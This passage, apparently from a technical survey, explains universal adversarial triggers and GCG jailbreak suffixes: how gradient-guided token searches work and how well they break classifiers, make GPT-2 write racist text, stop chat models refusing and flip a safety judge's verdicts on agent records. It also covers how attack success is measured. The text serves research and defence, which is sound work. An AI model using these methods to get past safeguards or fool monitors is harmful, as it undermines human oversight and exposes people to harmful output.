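| $(-1,1)$ | $(-1)\cdot1+1\cdot(-2)$ | −3 |
| $(2,0.5)$ | $2\cdot1+0.5\cdot(-2)$ | +1 |

The search chooses $(-1,1)$. One gradient is enough to score every token in the vocabulary, and for the models in the study, the scoring took less computation than running the model once.

Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small step against the gradient and moving to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly than the first-order swap. In the example, a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to $(-0.1, 0.2)$. The nearest token is still the one at $(0,0)$, so the trigger stays the same. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) later compared the two methods on positive movie reviews. The classifier's accuracy was 68% with the nearest-token method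 and 9% with the first-order swap.

Swapping one token for another is a large step, so the estimate can be wrong. Wallace and colleagues therefore use a beam search. It goes through the positions from left to right, computes the actual loss for the best-scoring candidates at each one, and keeps the few partial triggers with the lowest loss. Keeping several partial triggers instead of one made little difference for text classification but helped considerably with question answering.

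### Sentiment: three words against a movie review

The first target was an LSTM that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment from the trigger, since adding "awful" to a review arguably makes it more negative. They searched for triggers on development data and measured accuracy on separate test reviews. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of each positive review lowered accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another three-word trigger lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

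The ban on sentiment words makes the task much harder. When Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed them, repeating "bad" three times cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38%. Random sampling of words, guided by the model's loss, cut it to 11%, close to the 9% from gradient search, so the gradient gives little advantage when sentiment words are allowed.

### Inference: triggers that match dataset artefacts

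Each example in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. A model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the hypothesis. A model called Decomposable Attention labelled 89.46% of the entailment examples correctly before the attack, but when the added word was "nobody", it labelled 99.43% of them as contradictions. Each of the five most effective words reduced the accuracy of both this model and a second one on the entailment examples to about 1% or less.

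Some of these changed answers may not be mistakes, since a person who reads "nobody" before a hypothesis might also take it as a denial. But words with no negative meaning also changed answers, and those results are harder to excuse.

Wallace and colleagues explain the results by artefacts, accidental patterns in a dataset that connect certain words with certain labels. They measured these connections with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

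$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}.$$

The denominator is how often the word and the label would occur together if they were unrelated. For example, suppose a word appears in 0.1% of hypotheses and a third of hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, about 0.033% of examples would have both. If 0.09% actually do, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.0. A model can lower its training loss by learning that the word signals contradiction, without comparing the two sentences.

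Of all words in SNLI, "nobody" had the highest PMI with the contradiction label, and the nine other trigger words aimed at that label ranked above the 97th percentile. Wallace and colleagues then used high-PMI words as triggers without the gradient search. Putting "no" in front of entailment hypotheses cut the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy to 2.26%, and "tv" cut it to 1.45%. The "tv" result especially supports the artefact explanation, because "tv" is not a negation.

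Triggers largely failed to make models predict entailment. On contradiction examples, the best words lowered accuracy by an average of only 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A universal attack cannot exploit this, because one fixed word cannot increase the overlap for every pair.

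Similar patterns appear in newer networks. Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, tested triggers on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, across five tasks. They measured the triggers by fooling rate, as in the image work. Triggers of up to six tokens changed 43% of the labels on average, ranging from about 9% to 71% depending on the model and task. Four of the five tasks have only two labels, and a trigger that pushes every text to one label can change only the texts the model had given the other label, so 43% is a stronger result than it sounds.

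Tsymboi and colleagues also adapted an image method that disturbs a network's hidden layers instead of its final loss. Its triggers worked about as well as those of Wallace and colleagues on the model they were made for. The method usually worked best on the higher layers, which fine-tuning for a task changes the most, and the trigger words again had high PMI. Both findings fit the idea that triggers exploit what a model has learned from the data for one task.

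### Question answering: artefacts explain only part

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and a model answers each question by selecting a span of words from the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues put a short string, called a trigger, in front of each paragraph to make the model select an answer they had chosen, such as "new york" for every "where" question. The trigger contained this answer, and they optimized only the words around it, using 2,000 examples held out from the training data. They then tested the triggers on the development set and counted a success only if the model, BiDAF, selected exactly the chosen answer.

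They ran two controls. The first was the chosen answer alone. The second surrounded the answer with words strongly associated with the question type, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). They ranked the words that appear near answers by PMI, made 20 random triggers per question type from the top-ranked words, and reported the best.

| Question type | Optimized trigger | Chosen answer alone | Answer with high-PMI words |
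|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Who | 48.3% | 13.8% | 25.5% |
| When | 44.0% | 28.6% | 29.1% |
| Where | 46.7% | 16.9% | 19.9% |

Adding the answer alone is comparable to using the toaster picture in the patch experiment, since both show the model the target. Both had some effect, but optimizing the added text or patch had a much larger one.

High-PMI words accounted for little of the difference. Some trigger words matched the statistics, such as "because", which ranked highest before the answers to "why" questions. But "how" was in the trigger for "who" questions even though it never appeared within four words before a real answer to one. Shuffling the words around the answer also usually weakened the triggers, so a list of associated words does not explain the whole effect.

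Wallace and colleagues found a second cause, which is that the models match answers to question types. When they cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 100% of the time on "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the time on "why" questions. With only that word, the model could do little more than choose a phrase that looked like the right kind of answer. The triggers also kept working when the researchers swapped in a different answer of the same type, and the success rate on "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 44.5%.

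### GPT-2: a trigger for a kind of content

A classifier or a question-answering model chooses from a limited set of answers, while GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, writes free text. A fluent model will not write the same sentence after every input, so Wallace and colleagues tried to elicit racist text in general instead of a fixed output. Their loss sums $\log(1-p)$ over the tokens of a set of target sentences, where $p$ is the probability of each token given the trigger and the text so far, and it falls as the targets become more likely. Its slope is steepest for tokens that are already likely, whereas the slope of the usual $-\log p$ is steepest for unlikely ones.

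The researchers first took both the target sentences and the user inputs from tweets. They got similar results with thirty target sentences they wrote themselves and no user input, which made the search much simpler. The resulting trigger was six tokens long and made no sense as a phrase.

They used the trigger to generate 100 samples from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and labelled them by hand. They judged 98% to be racial or offensive, and 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger included a word for an ethnic group, but that word alone produced explicit racism in only 2 of 100 samples, so the other tokens mattered.

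The researchers acknowledge that such labels are highly subjective, and the four categories in their appendix add up to 110% although their definitions do not overlap. All 100 samples also began with the trigger and no user text. The 98% therefore measures how strongly the trigger steers GPT-2, but not how reliably it does so across different inputs, for which the paper gives a few examples. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the trigger did not have to overcome any refusals.

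### Triggers that read like ordinary text

A simple filter on word frequency could catch the trigger for positive reviews, because its words appear an average of 14 times in the training reviews, compared with about 6,700 times for the words of an ordinary review. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tried to make triggers that are harder to notice.

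The researchers used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Because the numbers are continuous, they could adjust them with gradient steps, as in an attack on pixels, instead of swapping tokens. After each step they moved the numbers back to within a fixed distance of their starting values, because the generator produces poor text when its input drifts too far. Image attacks also limit the size of the change, but here the limit served only to keep the phrase plausible. The researchers repeated this from 256 starting points and chose a trigger by weighing the classifier's accuracy against the phrase's naturalness, as measured by GPT-2.

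Natural wording made the attack a little weaker. With eight-word triggers, accuracy on positive movie reviews fell from 89.0% to 27.0%, while the method of Wallace and colleagues lowered it to 15.5%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 8.6%, compared with 2.9% for the earlier method. Song and colleagues then asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whether texts looked natural. The workers judged 44% of the texts with the new triggers natural, compared with 23% of those with the older triggers and 83% of the unaltered texts.

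On SNLI, the natural trigger for entailment examples cut accuracy to zero. But the trigger describes people taking a photo, which adds a claim the premise usually doesn't support, so a careful reader would also stop calling the result an entailment. As a trigger becomes more like ordinary language, it is more likely to mean something, which may change the correct label.

### Triggers against models that make decisions

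Song and colleagues attacked single-task classifiers. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) studied a newer kind of language model that performs many tasks. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, takes a developer's question and a document in separate fields and returns a probability for each possible answer, without writing any text. Developers use it to sort, route and screen content, and someone who controls the document can add words to it.

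Ordinary prompt injections, which instruct the model to give a certain answer, changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 paired tests. Liu and colleagues then searched for short suffixes by editing words at random and keeping the versions that changed Jev's probabilities most, which requires no access to the model's weights. To keep the suffixes from changing which answer was correct, they banned words that name the subject of the question, a stricter version of the 2019 ban on sentiment words.

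They searched for one suffix per dataset using ten documents and tested it on others. Across nine datasets, the suffixes flipped Jev's answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%), while a neutral note of similar purpose flipped none. The rate ranged from 10% on news stories to 67% on patents. Jev had confidently and correctly answered yes on all 264 documents, so the test didn't measure how often a suffix could flip a no to a yes.

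One suffix for a whole dataset did better overall than separate searches for individual documents, which succeeded on 32% of their targets. For images, by contrast, a universal attack is harder than attacking each image separately. The universal suffixes probably did better because each universal search could use up to 50,000 queries, while each separate search could use only 2,000.

Liu and colleagues also tested Jev as a safety judge that reads records of what AI agents have done. On one benchmark, inserting the same fixed note into 30 unseen records changed the verdict from unsafe to safe for 9 of them. On another benchmark, the best note changed only 1 of 30.

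A suffix found for one question sometimes worked on different questions about different documents. The average success rate over 72 pairings of datasets was 18%. One suffix, found on scientific papers, flipped 90–100% of the documents in five other datasets. These results are unlikely to be an artefact of a single dataset, because both the documents and the questions had changed. The suffixes did not work as instructions either. None told Jev what to answer, and Liu and colleagues tested five of them with a warning in the developer's question to ignore instructions in the document, which did not weaken them. The suffixes' effect depended on particular words in a particular order, and every altered version they tried flipped at most 4% of the documents.

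## Jailbreak suffixes: one string that stops a chat model refusing

The triggers of 2019 worked on classifiers and on GPT-2, which had no safety training to get past. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried similar searches on chat models trained to avoid harmful output. The searches mostly failed, but the researchers argued that the searches were too weak and that the models were probably not robust.

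### Early 2023: text attacks fail and image attacks succeed

Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations between a person and an assistant, cut each one off after a random number of turns, and let an attacker add up to 30 tokens in the user's turn. The attacker tried to make the reply contain a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker could not change the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the adversarial tokens never came directly before the reply. Earlier studies had let the attacker control the text right up to the output, which is easier.

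They tried two search methods. ARCA extends the first-order token swap that Wallace and colleagues used for triggers, and GBDA replaces the choice among tokens with a continuous approximation. GBDA succeeded at most 16% of the time. ARCA did better, depending on the model and on whether the tokens came before or after the user's question:

| Model | Safety training | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question |
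|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA, tuned for chat | No | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna, a further-tuned LLaMA | Yes | 6% | 8% |

Vicuna's low rates could mean that safety training had made it robust, or that ARCA was too weak to find the inputs that would break it. To find out which, the researchers built problems with known solutions. They fed GPT-2 passages from Wikipedia with every possible short token sequence in front, or a million random ones if there were too many, and recorded which token came next. After "Barack" the next token is nearly always "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make the model predict a closing bracket instead. The researchers then chose next tokens with a probability of about one in a million and tested whether each search method could find any sequence that produced them.

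Brute force had already solved every problem, so any failure was due to the search method. ARCA solved 11% of the problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. GBDA solved 3%, and 10% with the extra tokens. The researchers ran this test only on GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of computation, and assumed that a method that fails on GPT-2 would also fail on a safety-trained model. The problems may also be harder than finding a jailbreak, since many more than one in a million candidate strings might work as a jailbreak.

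Attacks using images provided more direct evidence. Some open models include a vision encoder that turns a picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside word embeddings. Carlini and colleagues started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, for up to 500 steps, until the model was likely to begin its reply with a chosen harmful opening. The attack succeeded every time on all three systems they tested, including Mini GPT-4, which uses Vicuna as its language model with the weights unchanged. Text attacks using thirty adversarial tokens had rarely worked on Vicuna.

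The researchers therefore conjectured that a better search over text could make safety-trained models produce harmful output. Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, confirmed this a month later.

### The target: an answer that begins by agreeing

Carlini and colleagues had optimized only for the first words of the reply, because they found that a model that starts with harmful text usually continues with it. Zou and colleagues also targeted the first words, but chose an affirmative opening that restates the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a description of what the user asked for. People writing jailbreaks by hand had already tried telling the model to begin this way, with limited success.

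Zou and colleagues decided against targeting a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and the model may be unlikely to produce the one the attacker writes down. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works for many.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the opening. Suppose the opening has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. The loss is then about 7.1, nearly all of it from the first token, which is improbable because the model would most likely start with an apology. If a suffix raises the first token's probability to 0.6, the loss drops to about 0.7.

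For a universal suffix, the losses for many requests are added together. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the requests, $y_j$ the affirmative opening written for request $x_j$, and $s$ a suffix of $\ell$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$. The search looks for

$$\min_{s\in\{1,\dots,V\}^{\ell}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}-\log p\,(y_j\mid x_j\,\|\,s),$$

where $x_j\,\|\,s$ is the request followed by the suffix, inside the chat template.

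At each step, the search adds up the gradients for the requests and uses the total to shortlist replacement tokens for every position in the suffix. It draws a random sample of these replacements, computes the exact summed loss for each, and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues named the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Before adding the gradients, they limit each one to a length of 1, which presumably stops a single request from deciding the shortlist. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier capped the loss of each image for a similar reason.

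The search begins with a single request in the sum and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the requests already there. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better suffixes than starting with the full set. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also went through its images one by one, but it computed each push for one image alone, so a push could undo earlier successes. GCG keeps the earlier requests in the sum, so it will usually choose another swap over one that helps the newest request but badly hurts the others.

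### The 2016 and 2023 objectives side by side

| Part of the problem | Universal perturbation, 2016 | Jailbreak suffix, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Photographs | Harmful requests |
| The one change | A shift for every pixel value | 20 tokens placed after the request |
| Limit on the change | A norm of at most $\xi$ | The number of tokens |
| Success on one input | The label differs from the earlier label | The model attempts what the request asks |
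| What the search does | Pushes each unfooled image across the nearest boundary | Lowers the summed loss on the affirmative openings |
| Required success rate | At least $1-\delta$ | None set in advance |
| Inputs used in the search | 10,000 | 25 |

The suffix objective is closer to the average-loss form that Shafahi and colleagues later used for images. Dividing its sum by $m$ gives an average without changing which suffix is best. The important difference is that a targeted universal perturbation has the same target label for every image, while the suffix objective has a different target $y_j$ for each request.

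The 2016 search for image perturbations tested directly for its goal, a changed label. The suffix search optimizes only for the first few words of an answer, though the attacker wants a full one, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak.

### Any added text counts, but the request has to survive

An attack on a classifier is convincing only if the right answer stays the same, so Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from their triggers for movie reviews. Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker can add any text to a chat model's prompt, because in principle none of it should make the model give harmful help. Zou and colleagues suspect that nobody had found such suffixes earlier partly because researchers were used to attacking classifiers, where a nonsense string is weak evidence of a flaw.

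The principle has exceptions because some additions do change whether a request is harmful. For example, a question about a poison is different if it comes with a toxicology report and a request to explain it. But a string of mostly meaningless tokens gives the model no such reason to answer.

The attacker has more freedom over what to add than in an image attack, but the suffix must stop the model refusing without overriding the request. A universal image perturbation can override its input and push most images to a few dominant labels. A suffix that did this would produce the same reply to every request, and the attacker would not get the answers they wanted.

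A jailbreak suffix must do more than change the model's output. Zou and colleagues give the example of a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke". It would be a nearly perfect universal attack by the 2016 definition, because it would change the output on almost every harmful request. It would also work on most chat models, and no one would need to search for it. But it is not a jailbreak, because the model complies only with a harmless request that replaced the harmful one.

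Some tests, such as checking the reply for refusal phrases, would count a suffix as successful even if it only made the model tell a joke. A search that targeted only the first token might even produce such a suffix, because "Sure" is a natural way to begin a joke. Targeting the first token had often been enough in attacks on models that take images, but Zou and colleagues found it risky with text alone. Their target opening therefore also restates the request, which a reply containing a joke is unlikely to do.

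This precaution does not always work. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) describes an optimized suffix that contained the words "perl" and "tutorial". The model treated them as part of the task and wrote a Perl programming tutorial instead of answering the harmful request. The paper therefore measures affirmative answers and harmful answers separately, and suffix attacks tended to score higher on the first.

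A model can also begin with the target opening and still not answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on every model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2, a newer model, almost never did. Gemma-2 usually gave the target opening and then stopped or continued with something unrealistic. One model interpreted a request about planting an explosive as a gardening question and recommended regular watering.

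Zhu and colleagues then checked whether a better search would have helped. Attacks with a lower final loss produced fewer refusals but more incomplete or off-topic answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. They also wrote the target opening into the model's reply, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and let the model continue. Outright refusals disappeared, but the share of real answers rose little. The earlier observation that models continue the way their replies begin is therefore less reliable for newer models, some of which may have been trained to recover from a bad start.

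A successful suffix thus has to produce a hundred different answers to a hundred different requests. However, Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, found that a suffix optimized on one request tends to produce the same layout, such as a numbered list of steps, in answers to other harmful requests. This is the nearest thing to a dominant label, but it affects the answers' format, not their subject.

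### One suffix for 25 requests, tested on 100 others

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with about 500 harmful instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and threats. They wrote 50 by hand and had a language model without safety training generate the rest from those examples. For each of two chat models, they used 25 of the instructions to search for a single 20-token suffix, then added it to 100 others.

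| Model | Separate suffix for each request | One suffix, the 25 requests in the search | One suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The attack's success rate was slightly lower on new requests than on those used to find the suffix, by 2 points for Vicuna and 4 for Llama-2. Universal perturbations on images show a similarly small drop. The 84% success rate for Llama-2 on new requests comes from only 100 tests, so its margin of error is about 7 points either way.

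Llama-2 is the more informative case because Vicuna is easy to break. AutoPrompt, an older search method, also succeeded on 98% of new requests to Vicuna, but on only 35% of those to Llama-2. Vicuna even answers some harmful requests without any attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to both models, and a strict judge found that Vicuna gave harmful answers to 24% of them and Llama-2 to none.

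On Llama-2, one suffix for many requests did much better than a separate suffix for each request. This reverses the image results, as Liu and colleagues also found on Jev. The comparison is again not quite fair. Both searches took 500 steps, but each step of the universal search tested its candidates on up to 25 requests and so used far more computation.

The 100 test requests were not used in the search, but they come from the same generator as the 25 that were, just as the ImageNet validation images come from the same collection as the training images. AdvBench also contains duplicates and near-duplicates, which Nguyen and colleagues avoided by using a reduced set of 50 requests. Some of the test requests may therefore have been close copies of requests in the search. The results show that one suffix works across many AdvBench requests, but they are weaker evidence that it works on harmful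 requests in general.

### What the judge counts as success

In the experiment above, an attack succeeded if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the task, which Zou and colleagues say may take human judgment to decide. Others have scored GCG differently. *ASETF* (2024) trained one suffix on 25 requests and scored it twice, by checking the start of the reply for a refusal and by asking a GPT model. Nguyen and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model that follows a rubric and rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

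| Source and model | Refusal wording | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ASETF*, Llama 2 | 88% | not used | 61% |
| *ASETF*, Vicuna | 90% | not used | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna | 90% | 36% | 34% |

The refusal check gives the highest number in every row, as expected, since it counts gibberish as a success. An 88% success rate on this check shows only that the suffix is universal at suppressing the wording of refusals. Only judges that read the answers can show whether it is universal at obtaining harmful help, and they gave the same suffix a 61% success rate.

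Neither the classifier nor the rubric is consistently stricter than the other. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements in *What Counts as Attack Success?* by running GCG on all 520 AdvBench instructions against two models and giving the same 1,040 replies to eight automated judges. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand. All eight judges agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labelled as successes.

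The scoring method also affected which model looked safer. Human labels put the two models close together, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. One classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as much more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%. The moderation tool checks the reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Word lists can fail in the same way. In the 2023 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna once produced the target insult and then added that it was joking, and the check still counted the attack as a success.

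The human rate of 4.2% is far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same Llama-2 model. The choice of judge cannot explain the gap, because success rates were below 8% under all eight judges. The difference must come from how the researchers ran the attack. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that success rates vary with the search budget, the model's configuration and the prompt template.

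Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If an attack's true success rate is 10%, and the judge recognises every success but also counts one failure in three as a success, the measured rate is 10% + 30%, or 40%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap for GCG on Gemma-2, where common judges reported almost 40% and the researchers' own labels gave 10%. This error inflates the scores of weak attacks the most, because they produce more failures to misjudge. Chouldechova and colleagues add that nonsense suffixes may confuse the model into odd replies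 that judges often misread as successes, which would favour suffix attacks over attacks in ordinary language.

Some judges agree well with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 400 labelled replies, some of them produced by GCG attacks. The best, JADES, matched the human labels 92% of the time. JADES comes from the same work as the 400 replies, but it also came first on a second set from other researchers, with 95% agreement.

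### One suffix, the best suffix or any of several

Searches that start from different random seeds end in different suffixes, and some suffixes work much better than others. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) therefore runs each search ten times. Each run optimizes a suffix on 10 AdvBench requests and tests it on the other 510, and the paper reports the average, worst and best success rates.

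The best and average success rates over several runs of the search support different claims. Suppose three runs produce suffixes that work on 84%, 40% and 20% of new requests. The best result shows that one suffix can work on most requests to the model, the kind of claim Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made about images. The average, 48%, shows what an attacker can expect from one run. If the researchers choose the best suffix by its score on the test requests, the 84% is probably a little too high, because those requests are no longer unseen. The single-model rates that Zou and colleagues report come from one suffix per model, so they show that such suffixes exist but not how reliably GCG finds them.

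GCG usually picks the suffix with the lowest loss, which is not necessarily the one that works best. *AmpleGCG* (2024) tested the other suffixes generated during the search and found that many of them worked. It counts an attack on a request as successful if any one suffix works.

That way of counting abandons the original meaning of "universal". Suppose ten suffixes each work on a different, random 20% of requests. The chance that at least one works on a given request is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, although each suffix fails on 80% of requests. If all ten work on the same 20%, the combined rate stays at 20%. A high "any of several" rate therefore shows that the model has many weaknesses, which matters if an attacker can try again, but not that one string works on most requests.

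Zou and colleagues report success rates for single suffixes and for sets of suffixes on models they had not optimized on. On GPT-4, their best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests, and at least one of several succeeded on 46.9%. They describe the bars in one chart as the average over three suffixes in the caption but as the maximum in the text, so a reader cannot tell which the bars show.

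Repeated sampling raises the success rate in the same way, even without a suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% for its own method on Llama 2 and 31% for GCG, but gave its method 392 tries per request and GCG only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. The refusal check found at least one success for every request, and the rubric judge did for half of them. A suffix that gets several tries should be compared with the plain request given the same number of tries.

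### Suffixes that are partly readable

GCG starts from a meaningless string and changes one token at a time without favouring real sentences, so most of the resulting text is a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and pieces of computer code. Zou and colleagues noticed that some suffixes contained phrases with a recognisable meaning, though others had much less structure. One included what reads like an instruction to repeat the first sentence and begin agreeably, which is roughly the behaviour GCG optimizes for. They had the impression that such phrases were more common when they optimized on several requests and models together, but they did not measure this.

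Zou and colleagues contrast this with adversarial changes to images, which usually mean nothing to people. The contrast is weaker for universal perturbations, because people can recognise some of them, such as the sea lion pattern. An attack that has to work on many inputs may tend to pick up features with a general meaning, in both text and images.

If the readable phrases caused a suffix's whole effect, a plain instruction would work just as well. Zou and colleagues tried such an instruction, asking models directly to start their reply with the affirmative opening. On GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 5.7% of requests, compared with 34.3% for the better of two suffixes optimized on Vicuna. On Pythia-12B, an open model, the instruction worked nearly every time and the suffixes added nothing. The experiment is similar to the control in *Adversarial Patch* that used a picture of a toaster. On a model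 that refuses reliably, most of a suffix's effect must come from something other than a readable request to agree.

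## Searching over pixels and searching over tokens

Attackers find both universal perturbations and jailbreak suffixes by minimizing the same kind of loss, but they search very different spaces. They can adjust pixels in small steps but must replace tokens whole. This difference largely explains why reliable attacks on chat models came ten years after the first adversarial images.

### Small steps and jumps

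The gradient $g$ describes how the loss changes near the current input. If the input changes by a tiny amount $d$, the loss changes by about $g\cdot d$. This estimate gets worse for larger changes because the loss curves.

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the current token was at $(0,0)$ and the gradient there was $(1,-2)$. The first-order token swap chose the token at $(-1,1)$, with an estimated change in loss of −3. Suppose that the true change is

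$$g\cdot d+2\|d\|_2^2,$$

where the second term represents the curvature.

| Change $d$ | Gradient's estimate | Curvature | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small step $(-0.1,0.2)$ | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Swap to $(-1,1)$ | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Swap to $(1,1)$ | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| Swap to $(2,0.5)$ | +1 | +8.5 | +9.5 |

The small step lowers the loss by 0.4, close to the predicted 0.5. The swap that looked best raises the loss by 1, and the other two raise it more, so the attacker has no swap that lowers the loss. If the two numbers were pixel values, the attacker could keep taking small steps, recomputing the gradient after each, and reach the lowest point at $(-0.25,0.5)$, where the loss is 0.625 below its starting value.

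An attacker changing pixels can always make the gradient reliable by taking a smaller step, since halving the step halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to a quarter. This doesn't work for tokens, because the vocabulary fixes the step sizes.

Strictly speaking, pixels are discrete too, because an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. But the levels are ordered and close together, so rounding to the nearest one changes little, which is why Carlini and colleagues call pixels "(near) continuous". Their image attacks on chat models started from random noise and put practically no limit on how much the image could change, but the finished images stayed close to that noise.

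### Swapping tokens: HotFlip, AutoPrompt and GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first-order token swap to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every character in the alphabet, with the current character's entry set to 1 and all others set to 0. Replacing "a" with "b" changes the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "b" from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss is the gradient's entry for "b" minus its entry for "a".

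HotFlip is fast because it estimates the effect of every possible single-character replacement by running the model once forward and once backward. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 such replacements, and testing each one exactly would take a separate run of the model. With at most 10% of the characters changed, HotFlip made a news classifier give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 on more than 90% of stories.

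HotFlip did much worse on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the new word had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, so that the sentence would keep its meaning. They found successful attacks for only 41 movie reviews, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Attackers who add a meaningless trigger or suffix don't have to follow these restrictions.

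The estimate treats the entries of a one-hot vector as continuous, but they can only be 0 or 1, so it can be badly wrong for a full swap. Later methods therefore use the gradient only to choose a few candidates, then run the model on each one. Suppose the vocabulary in the example also has a token at $(-0.5,0.5)$. It ranks second by gradient, with an estimated effect of −1.5 and a true effect of −0.5. Taking the top-ranked token, $(-1,1)$, raises the loss by 1, while testing the top two leads to $(-0.5,0.5)$, which lowers the loss. Wallace and colleagues found that testing several candidates per position, instead of taking the top-ranked one, greatly improved their triggers.

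Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used such a shortlist for a helpful purpose. They looked for a fixed sequence of tokens that could be joined to any input to get a language model to perform a task it was never fine-tuned for. At each step, their search takes one position in the sequence, shortlists tokens for it by gradient, tests each one exactly and keeps the best. With the resulting prompt, the model RoBERTa judged 91.4% of movie reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. The better prompt made no sense as a phrase, so a nonsensical universal trigger can also improve a model's answers.

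GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in that it considers every position in the suffix at each step, not just one. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 candidates per step. AutoPrompt tests all of them at a single position, while GCG tests about 26 at each of 20 positions. Zou and colleagues call the change "seemingly minor" and were surprised by how much it helped. They don't explain the effect, but AutoPrompt may waste steps when the position it chose in advance has no good replacement.

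With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and even GCG tests fewer than 0.1% of them at each step. GCG also takes much more computation than an image attack. Over 500 steps, it evaluates 256,000 candidates for one request, while an image attack with the same number of steps needs only 500 gradients.

Another complication with text is that chat services split it into tokens themselves, and a new token can change how its neighbours split. Wallace and colleagues turned the trigger back into text and split it again after every swap. Their triggers had only a few tokens, so the problem rarely affected the search, but it can occur in more places in a longer suffix.

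### Soft prompts and the way back to words

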